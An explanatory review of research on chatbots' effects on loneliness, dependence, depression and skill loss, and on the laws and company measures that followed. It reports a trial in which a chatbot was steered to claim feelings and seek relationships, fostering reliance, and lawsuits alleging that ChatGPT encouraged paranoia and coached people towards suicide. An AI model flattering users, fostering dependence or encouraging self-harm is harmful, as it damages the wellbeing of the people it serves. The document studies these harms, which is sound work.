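Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week trial with 981 adults, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They registered their questions in advance, according to Phang and colleagues, whose study of ChatGPT logs was part of the same project.

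On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks but socialised slightly less with other people. Nobody was assigned to go without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

The differences between versions were small. People with the expressive voice ended up 0.03 points less lonely than people who used text, on a scale from 1 to 4 (about 0.04 standard deviations), and 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, on a scale from 1 to 5 (about 0.15 standard deviations). People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their topics freely, but 0.06 points less dependent.

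Even these comparisons aren't fully randomised, because Fang and colleagues adjusted them for how long people talked, which depended on the version they had. Users of the expressive voice talked for about six minutes a day and users of text for about four. When researchers adjust for something the treatment changed, the groups they compare may no longer be alike.

Participants who talked for longer were lonelier, socialised less and showed more dependence and compulsive use. But they chose how long to talk, so the trial can't show whether longer conversations made them lonelier or lonely people talked for longer. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot through the night.

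Later trials came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the chatbot's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", meaning inclined to joke, claim feelings and show a personal interest in the user. They also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional matters or British politics.

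The ratings in the first three rows of the table below are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding chatbot | Emotional compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | 10.3 points higher | 3.5 points higher |
| Relying on the chatbot | 2.7 points higher | 8.6 points higher |
| Willingness to share personal information | 2.5 points higher | 6.7 points higher |
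| Emotional health | No difference | 0.06 SD worse |

The relationship-seeking chatbot made people feel better straight after a conversation, but this benefit faded over the month. People also found it more engaging, but this advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. They became sadder about conversations ending, especially in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

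Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who increasingly wanted the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. They found it in 23 percent of participants. To express how much a chatbot's style affects this, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with the exposure − risk without it)

There was one additional person with the pattern for every 23 who used the relationship-seeking chatbot instead of the relationship-avoiding one. For people who had both a relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional topics, the figure was one in every 11. The pattern is a trend in people's ratings over a month, not a diagnosis, so "harm" is a strong word for it.

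People who talked about their feelings may have had worse emotional health than people who talked about politics because they missed a benefit, rather than because the conversations harmed them. A separate group of 1,506 people had just one conversation and returned a month later. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had talked about their feelings all month, and worse than that of people who had talked about politics all month. But Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

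### Advice, and people who would have got worse anyway

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports another trial led by the institute, in which 2,302 British adults were asked to talk to GPT-4o once, for 20 minutes. One group discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Right afterwards, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower on well-being than the control group. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared, although three quarters of those who received personal advice said they had followed it.

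The researchers also counted people whose depression or anxiety had become clinically worse by then. In every group, including the one that talked about hobbies, the figure was about 6 to 8 percent. Without a control group, someone could have reported that one in 14 people deteriorated after taking advice from a chatbot. The comparison suggests that the advice caused few, if any, of these cases.

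However, the trial can't rule out a modest harm. If the nine groups were of equal size, about 250 people discussed hobbies, and the trial could reliably detect only differences of at least about 5 percentage points. The two groups being compared both talked to a chatbot, so neither shows what would have happened without one. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies, a protection ordinary users can't count on.

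Chatbots built for mental health support may do more good. Perlis and colleagues cite a randomised trial that found a benefit from a chatbot trained to discuss mental health symptoms. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial among students at US universities, which tested whether Flourish, an app with a well-being chatbot, raises well-being, prevents it from falling, or does both. Flourish guides people to research-based activities, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT or companion chatbots.

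A 21-day trial summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found no overall benefit or harm from a companion chatbot. It assigned 183 people to talk to the chatbot or play word games every day, and the two groups did not differ on average in loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

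### Two weeks without a chatbot

Researchers can study how chatbots affect existing users by having those users stop using them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to avoid AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses, and the researchers checked participants' accounts for messages sent from other devices.

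After two weeks without AI, people were 0.10 SD less lonely than the control group. They also saw other people in person more often and felt better supported. In a survey two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. Going without AI had no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being.

Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3 percent of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of ChatGPT. A chatbot may therefore make people slightly lonelier by answering questions they would otherwise have asked someone else, even if it never says anything emotional. This harm would not show up as distress in conversation logs.

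The result needs replication. Zhao and colleagues designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, and small trials that find an effect smaller than they were designed to detect often exaggerate it. About 26 percent of the control group dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the group that went without AI. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who expected a break to help may have answered accordingly. The researchers recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

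The effect may also have varied from person to person. When people described how their social lives had changed during the two weeks, about 42 percent reported an improvement, 42 percent little or no change, and 9 percent a worse or mixed experience. These answers are impressions, and some of the changes might have happened anyway, but they give little reason to assume that everyone shifts by 0.1 SD.

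### What a null result can rule out

Most of these trials found no effect on general well-being or emotional health. A typical person is therefore unlikely to become much unhappier after a month of short conversations, but the results are less reassuring for a whole population.

Kirk and colleagues estimated that the relationship-seeking chatbot changed emotional health by 0.00 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.05 SD worse to 0.05 SD better. If everyone got worse by 0.05 SD, about 280,000 more people in every 100 million would pass a cutoff of 2 SD. The results are consistent with harm of that size or a similar benefit. For emotional conversations, the same calculation gives about 340,000 more people, with a range from 55,000 to 660,000. That figure compares two topics of conversation, so it doesn't estimate how many people chatbots have made ill.

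Researchers could narrow these ranges by combining trials. This would be easier if the trials used the same questionnaires and made the same comparison. Fang and colleagues compared versions of ChatGPT, Luettgau and colleagues compared topics, and Zhao and colleagues compared two weeks without AI to one day, so their results can't simply be averaged.

### Surveys of use and symptoms

Surveys reach more people than trials and cover ordinary use. Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 US adults in April and May 2025, of whom 10.3 percent used AI at least daily. Among daily users, 32.0 percent had at least moderate symptoms of depression, compared with 25.9 percent of everyone else. After the researchers accounted for age, income, education and similar factors, daily users had 29 percent higher odds of these symptoms.

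People who used AI once a day scored about 1.1 points (roughly 0.16 SD) higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it. This difference is larger than the effects on emotional health in the UK AI Security Institute's trials. But people who used AI several times a day scored only 0.9 points higher than people who never used it. If AI caused depressive symptoms, one might expect the heaviest users to have the most.

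The association was strongest among people aged 45 to 64. In that group, daily AI users had 54 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey found no significant association among those aged 18 to 24, although many of the best-known severe cases involve young people. It didn't include anyone under 18.

*Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between depressive symptoms and how often students used AI overall. Students who used it for companionship had slightly more symptoms, but so did those who used it for writing or programming, and those who used it to search for information had fewer. These links probably reflect which students use AI for each purpose more than its emotional effects, since it is hard to see why help with code would be worse for someone's mood than companionship.

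### Why distressed people may use chatbots more

Depression could be a cause of chatbot use rather than a result of it, which researchers call reverse causation. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study by Dorit Hadar Shoval, which found that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for mental health support. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had.

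The figures from Perlis and colleagues can also be read in this direction. About 12.5 percent of the people with at least moderate depression used AI daily, compared with just under 10 percent of the others. If depression made people that much more likely to use AI daily, it would produce the whole gap in depression between daily users and everyone else, even if AI had no effect on mood. Perlis and colleagues say their results fit either direction equally well, or neither. Losing a job, for example, might lead to both depression and AI use.

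Surveys of psychosis have the same difficulty. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) related people's risk of psychosis to how often and why they used AI. They surveyed people only once, so their data can't show whether the risk or the AI use came first.

The link between chatbots and distress can also strengthen from one survey to the next without chatbots doing more harm, if distressed young people are taking them up faster than others. *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (Powell, 2026) describes a survey of 1,727 people, which found that almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 used AI for mental health advice, up from one in eight a year earlier. Most of those who used AI this way hadn't told a parent or doctor, so adults' reports would miss them.

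### Asking the same people repeatedly

A panel study surveys the same people several times, so researchers can see whether heavier chatbot use comes before worse symptoms or after them. They can check whether use in January predicts symptoms in June among people who were equally well in January, and whether symptoms in January predict use in June. Diel and colleagues summarised a study of adolescents in which earlier symptoms predicted later use, but not the reverse.

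*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey didn't have significantly lower well-being at the second, once the researchers accounted for their well-being at the first survey and their chatbot use at the second. The researchers did find an indirect link. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the second survey saw less of other people and had lower well-being.

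However, Zhang and colleagues measured the important parts of this chain (chatbot use, time with other people and well-being) in the same survey at the end of the year, so unhappiness could have led people to withdraw and talk to chatbots more. The indirect effects were also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 SD. Finally, 63 percent of the original participants didn't return, which could have biased the results if people who had been harmed were less likely to answer.

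A study would need at least three surveys to see whether people first use a chatbot more, then see less of their friends and then feel worse. The surveys should be less than a year apart, since someone could become dependent on a chatbot and recover between two annual surveys. Even then, something else could cause both the heavier chatbot use and the worse mood. For example, a person who divorces in March may use a chatbot more in April and be depressed in May.

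### Outages, releases and updates

A natural experiment, such as an outage, can avoid this problem. If sleep trackers showed that a chatbot's users slept longer on nights when it was down, but users of other chatbots didn't, the chatbot had probably been keeping them up. Researchers could repeat the comparison for each outage, and consistent results would make coincidence a less likely explanation.

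Outages usually last only hours, so they can reveal effects on sleep or mood that night but not on friendships or depression. Some users will switch to another chatbot. Losing a chatbot can also be upsetting, and Kirk and colleagues mention reports of distress when AI companions became unavailable. A researcher who found worse moods during an outage could mistake this distress for evidence that the chatbot normally benefits people.

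Staggered releases allow longer comparisons. If a company releases a new memory feature in one country in January and in another in April, researchers can compare how loneliness changes in each between January and April. If the feature caused a change in the first country, the same change should appear in the second after April. The comparison could mislead researchers if the company chose the first country because use was already growing quickly there. Companies could avoid this by randomizing the order of release, sacrificing little because everyone would eventually get the feature.

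To study a model update that reaches everyone at once, as the GPT-4o update did, researchers also need to know how users felt beforehand, and they can't collect that information afterward. Researchers who surveyed the same several thousand users about their mood and sleep every week would already have it whenever a company changed its model. Because companies update chatbots several times a year, researchers could test many changes this way without starting a new study for each one.

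### Linking chatbot use to health registers

Some countries, including Denmark, keep national registers of hospital treatment and prescriptions. Researchers can use these registers to count admissions among people who use chatbots and people who don't. Unlike the search of Danish psychiatric notes by Østergaard's group, this method doesn't depend on doctors asking about chatbots and writing down the answer.

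National totals alone would be a poor guide. In an invented example, a country has 6 million people and 1,500 first psychotic episodes a year. One person in ten uses a chatbot heavily, and the chatbot causes one extra episode for every 10,000 heavy users.

| Illustrative group | People | Episodes expected without chatbots | Additional episodes | Usual range of chance variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
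| Whole country | 6 million | 1,500 | 60 | ±76 |
| Heavy users | 600,000 | 150 | 60 | ±24 |

The 60 additional episodes would be within normal yearly variation in the national total, but among heavy users they would be a 40 percent increase, far more than chance would explain. A flat national trend would therefore not show that chatbots are safe, and a rising one could come from changes in diagnosis, drug use or the number of hospital beds.

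Identifying heavy users requires data from the companies, or from users who agree to share their records. Researchers would also have to account for reverse causation, because people who are becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot day and night. Comparing each person's risk before and after they began heavy use removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as genes or childhood, but not the effect of an illness that began just before the heavy use. Dated usage records would help, especially if doctors could also establish when the first symptoms appeared.

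Randomisation could in principle remove reverse causation. A company might offer a free subscription to randomly chosen people and let researchers follow everyone through the registers. But many people would ignore the offer, and others would use a chatbot without it. If the offer led only one person in ten to start using a chatbot, and use doubled a risk of one in 10,000, the trial would need about 16 million people in each group instead of 235,000. Each group would be larger than the population of Denmark, so the trial would need several countries or a very large company.

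Registers could show more about moderately severe harm. First prescriptions for antidepressants or sleeping pills are far more common than psychotic episodes, so researchers could study them with fewer people. But registers capture these problems only when people seek treatment. If chatbots led some people to see a doctor sooner, prescriptions would rise even though nobody's health had got worse. Prescriptions would fall if others confided in a chatbot instead of a doctor. Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by sending a symptom questionnaire to a random sample of people in the register.

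## What is known about small cognitive effects

A student who asks a chatbot to solve a homework problem may miss what they would have learned by working it out. The student gets a correct answer and saves time, so they have no reason to complain. The loss isn't visible in the finished homework, and a company that searched its chat logs would see only that the user was satisfied.

Data on AI use at work have the same limitation. They show people applying skills they already have, but not whether those people are forming new ones. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the "stock–formation gap". Experiments can measure learning, but only in groups far smaller than the population of chatbot users.

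Researchers have studied whether using chatbots makes people learn less from a task, give up sooner when they have no help, get worse at something they could already do, or get worse at spotting mistakes in an answer. The evidence is strongest that people learn less and weakest that they get worse at spotting mistakes.

### Less learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in autumn 2023. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, with a GPT-4 tutor instructed to withhold direct answers, or without AI. After each practice session, all the students took a test without help. The researchers repeated this for four topics.

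| Practice with | Practice grades compared with no AI | Grades on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower (0.19 SD) |
| GPT-4 tutor | 127% higher | About the same (0.01 SD lower) |

The differences in standard deviations come from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which compares experiments of this kind. A loss of 0.19 SD would move an average student down to about the 42nd percentile. Students did not think ChatGPT had made them learn less, according to The Hechinger Report, so a survey of their opinions would have missed the effect. Because the tests came soon after practice, the trial can't show whether the gap would have grown or closed by the end of the year.

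Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults. They gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, the programmers who had had access scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the others. Shen and Tamkin report the gap as 17 percent, although it is about 15 percent of the available points. The gap is 0.74 SD, much larger than the students' loss, but a trial this small gives only a rough estimate.

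The programmers without AI ran into more errors, typically three compared with one for those who had it, and had to work out what had gone wrong. This may be why the gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about debugging (finding and explaining errors in code). How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who let it write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two others also let it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so perhaps better learners ask more questions. The session took about an hour, and nobody needed the library for their job.

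Other experiments found no harm or found a benefit. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* lists one in which unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 SD, and another in which two AI tools left scores almost unchanged. *AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) cites a study in which physics undergraduates learned more from an AI tutor designed for their lessons than their peers did in an active-learning class.

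*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) pooled 11 results from programming education. The average effect was a gain of 0.14 SD, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.47. Some of these studies let students use AI during the test, so the average can't separate what students learned from what they could do with AI's help. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, another meta-analysis, found no significant difference between shorter and longer periods of use. This gives no sign that harm builds up over time, but comparing separate studies is a weak test.

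The results may conflict because the effect depends on which part of the work the AI does. An AI tutor that explains a step may help a student learn it, while a chatbot that completes the step takes away the student's chance to practice it.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In two, participants solved fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that had the answer ready. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and asked everyone to solve three more problems alone. The third experiment did the same with reading comprehension. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

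| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI / without AI | Skipped, after AI / without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on an unaided test at the start. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that people give up sooner is therefore less consistent than the evidence that they solve fewer problems.

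In the second experiment, 61 percent of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. When they later worked without it, they solved 65 percent of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. As with the programmers, people chose how to use the AI, so this comparison isn't randomised.

Participants earned the same amount however many problems they solved. Some may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing their helper or saw no point in trying, rather than because they had become less persistent. The review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) also warns that such a drop may reflect motivation or adjustment to changed conditions. The test came immediately after 10 to 15 minutes of use, and nobody knows whether the effect lasts until the next day.

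*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which earlier AI use did not harm participants' performance once they no longer had the AI, and modestly improved it among the less educated. But the follow-up questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so they may have remembered what the AI had told them.

### Losing an existing skill

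The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skills after using AI comes from an image-detection system, not a chatbot. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 but switched it off on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

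The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI system was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. The drop remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex.

However, the patients may have differed in other ways. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the total number of examinations nearly doubled. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI in the earlier period. Either the doctors had become worse even with AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change.

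*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no lasting loss in how often doctors found polyps. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3 percent of patients before they used AI and 27.2 percent after the researchers removed it. Their odds of finding one were 0.93 times as high as before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In the Polish study, the odds fell to 0.69 times their earlier level. The Norwegian results don't fit a lasting loss that large, though the two studies counted different growths.

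Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may be temporary. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A study that followed doctors for three years also found no decline in detection without AI, and the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls it a "reassuring signal". But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

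This evidence doesn't transfer easily to chatbots, because a chatbot can take over reasoning and writing, while the colonoscopy system only marks areas on the screen and the doctor does the rest.

### Worse checking

People who use chatbots need to notice when an answer is wrong. The debugging questions in Shen and Tamkin's quiz come close to testing this, and programmers who had learned with AI trailed those who had learned without it by the most on these questions. But the quiz measured whether they could find errors when asked, not whether they would check an AI's code at work.

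People may also look less carefully while AI is helping them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support. Neither result shows that people keep looking less carefully once the AI is gone.

One study described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) followed people over several weeks. They judged claims more accurately with AI, but their accuracy on new items immediately after using it declined from week to week. Their accuracy before receiving help in each session did not detectably improve either, so they don't seem to have learned how to check claims by using the AI.

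Surveys of critical thinking are less informative. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites a survey of 299 science and engineering students in which those who routinely used and trusted AI reported less reflection and critical thinking. This may be because students who dislike thinking hard are the most eager to use AI.

### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, popularised the idea that chatbots leave users with "cognitive debt". The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people while they wrote essays. Those who used ChatGPT had the least connected activity across different parts of the brain and felt less ownership of their essays.

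Lower connectivity during the task isn't surprising, since writing an essay and asking a chatbot for one are different activities. To show a loss of ability, the researchers would have to test how well people write, reason or remember afterwards.

The more worrying result was that people who had used ChatGPT remained less engaged when they later wrote without it. But this comes from a final session with only 18 participants, and comparing two groups of nine can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3 standard deviations, far larger than the effects in the school trial. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also criticise the analysis of the recordings, inconsistent reporting and a lack of transparency that makes the results hard to reproduce. The study justifies larger experiments but doesn't show that ChatGPT damages the brain.

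### When giving up a skill counts as harm

Many people who own a calculator can no longer do long division quickly, but few would consider this harmful. The calculator saves them time and is almost never wrong. The same could be true of a programmer who forgets the syntax of a language or a manager who no longer drafts routine emails. *AI to Learn 2.0* gives the example of a student who leaves the arithmetic to a tool and focuses on explaining why an equation applies.

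Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, reply that a person with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate and whether the result makes sense, whereas a chatbot can take over the whole problem. They call accepting its answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". This objection doesn't apply to someone who asks only for a hint, because they still do most of the reasoning.

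Giving up a skill is harmful if the person needs it to judge what the AI produces. A programmer who can't read code can't tell whether the AI's code is safe to run. This matters less as AI makes fewer mistakes, but somebody still has to be able to check how many it makes.

It is also harmful if people lose the skill without choosing to. A doctor may get worse at colonoscopy because a hospital installed a new system, and the Turkish students couldn't weigh a loss they hadn't noticed. Giving up some learning to use AI can be a bad trade even when people choose it. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned less on average with AI and did not finish significantly faster.

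The case for calling it harm is strongest when a person never learns the skill. An adult who has forgotten long division once understood it and could probably relearn it. Liu and colleagues note that a child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a machine can do both. A school might therefore forbid a tool that an accountant could sensibly use.

### What population data could show

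The largest study of learning so far uses records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. Rismanchian and colleagues compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to work on an interactive graph. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the time college students spent on word problems relative to graph problems gradually fell, and was down 27 percent after eleven quarters. The drop was 31 percent among high school students and 9 percent among middle school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. In supervised placement tests, the time students spent on the two types of problem did not diverge, so it is unlikely that they had just become faster at word problems.

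The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25 percent relative to graph problems (confidence interval 2 to 44 percent). For illustration, if 60 percent of students had answered correctly before, about 53 percent would now. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85 percent, presumably because students were using AI to answer. Anyone who looked only at unsupervised scores would have concluded that students were improving.

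Scores fell under supervision and rose without it, and these changes could have separate causes, although Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain both. Cheating would explain only the rise. The test data begin in 2020, so disruption to schools during the pandemic could have contributed to the fall if it affected word problems more than graph problems. The researchers also couldn't see who had used AI, and their data on study time and test results came from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS.

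Other population data could show whether the pattern extends beyond mathematics, but each source has its own confounders.

| Measure | What it could reveal | What else could change the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Short unaided tests of the same people every few months | Whether heavy users fall behind others who started at the same level | Familiarity with the test, dropouts, secret use of AI |
| Supervised school examinations | Less learning in a whole year group | New curricula, the pandemic, easier or harder marking |
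| Professional examinations | Missing skills among new doctors, lawyers or engineers | Changes in training and in who qualifies to sit the exam |
| Adult skill surveys | Loss of literacy, numeracy or problem-solving | Ageing, migration, earlier schooling, people who refuse to take part |

Secret AI use is a serious problem for any test that people take at home. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, about 25 percent still did, despite explicit warnings. They had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings.

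Professional examinations can miss the people most affected. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and looked for a pattern in their practice records that might indicate AI use. Programmers who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly, but this association did not appear among those who had made the rosters of elite contests. The study suggests that qualifying for these contests screens out people who let AI replace their practice. Similarly, average scores on a medical licensing exam could stay the same while more students fail to reach the exam.

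Adult skill surveys reach people who have left education, but the OECD tests adults' literacy and numeracy only about once a decade. Its latest round was in 2022 and 2023, before most adults had used chatbots for long, so it could serve as a baseline. A decline by the next round could have many causes. It would be stronger evidence of an effect from chatbots if it were concentrated in skills that chatbots can replace and among people who use them for those tasks, much as the ALEKS study compared two types of problem.

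### A mild harm without a severe end

Some types of harm may never reach the most severe levels. Someone who never learns algebra may miss out on a career, which is a serious loss, but learning less isn't known to progress to psychosis or hospitalization. If every case stays mild or moderate, mild cases can't be used to predict severe ones, so the accident triangle doesn't apply.

Small losses of ability could still add up. Liu and colleagues suggest that when AI finishes tasks in seconds, working alone starts to feel slower and harder, so people delegate more and practice even less. Their experiments were too brief to test this. If they are right, the loss of ability would be larger, but it would be the same kind of harm.

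Lost skill can severely harm other people. A slightly less attentive doctor might miss a growth that later kills a patient, or an engineer might overlook a dangerous error in an AI's code. The harm depends on the job as well as on how much skill someone has lost, since a novelist could forget all their mathematics without endangering anyone. Counting people with slightly weaker skills would therefore be a poor way to predict deaths.

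For most users, a better measure of the harm is the number of people affected multiplied by the average loss. For example, using invented figures, if 10 million students each needed five extra hours to learn what they missed, they would lose 50 million hours in total.

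## Do extreme cases distort priorities?

Because news reports and lawsuits about chatbots mostly concern suicide and psychosis, companies and lawmakers may be neglecting milder harms that affect more people. The Hemingway Report, a newsletter about mental health, illustrates this with an invented user, Marcus, who has chatted with an AI companion for five months, partly because it seems more interested in him than his friends do. He doesn't think he is lonely and never has a crisis. The newsletter says that suicide and psychosis demand a response, but that the debate has largely missed slow changes like his.

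Uneven publicity distorts priorities only if companies and lawmakers follow it and their effort would do more good elsewhere. Their record since 2025 shows how far they have followed it. Whether their effort would do more good elsewhere depends on numbers nobody has measured and on a moral question about adding up small harms.

### Crisis measures and everyday rules

The lawsuits concentrate on severe harm. A California court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In October 2026, at least eight states sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people towards suicide, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

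Some of OpenAI's safety measures have the same focus. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative whom the company may alert. The company sends an alert only after software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern and trained reviewers check the situation, so someone like Marcus would never trigger one.

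Other measures deal with everyday use. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a version for users under 18 that reminds them to take breaks and guides them through homework when they seem to want a shortcut. Under the company's rules, this version shouldn't encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

California has moved in a similar direction. Its first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, mainly requires procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. The second, Adam's Law, is named after Adam Raine, the teenager who died in April 2025 after months of conversation with ChatGPT. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* presents the law's purpose as preventing such deaths, but many of the law's rules concern ordinary conversations. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), companies must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots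 from flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on chatbots for emotional support. By default, a child may chat for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

New York went further in October 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists 12 features that a companion chatbot may not have when talking to a minor, and only one of them mentions suicide or self-harm.

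| Measure | Provisions for crises | Provisions for everyday use | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Referral to crisis services | Break reminders every three hours | All users, but reminders only for known minors |
| Trusted Contact | Alert to a person the user chose | None | Adults who sign up |
| ChatGPT for Teens | Alerts to parents, stricter rules on self-harm and eating disorders | Break reminders, homework guidance, no encouragement of dependence | Users under 18 |
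| Adam's Law, California | Crisis referral, then an alert to a parent or a direct link to a helpline | Time limits, limits on flattery and reliance | Users under 18 |
| New York's law | No promotion of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | No flattery, personal opinions or simulated relationships | Users under 18 |

More such rules may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. One Michigan bill that has passed one chamber covers emotional design and attempts to maximise engagement, but does not cover detecting users at risk.

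One boy's death led to rules for every child who uses a companion chatbot in California, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that publicity about deaths draws effort away from milder harm. Adults have much less protection. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company can avoid checking ages by giving everyone the protections meant for children, but otherwise adults go without them. Yet in the survey by Perlis and colleagues, the link between daily AI use and depression was strongest among people aged 45 to 64.

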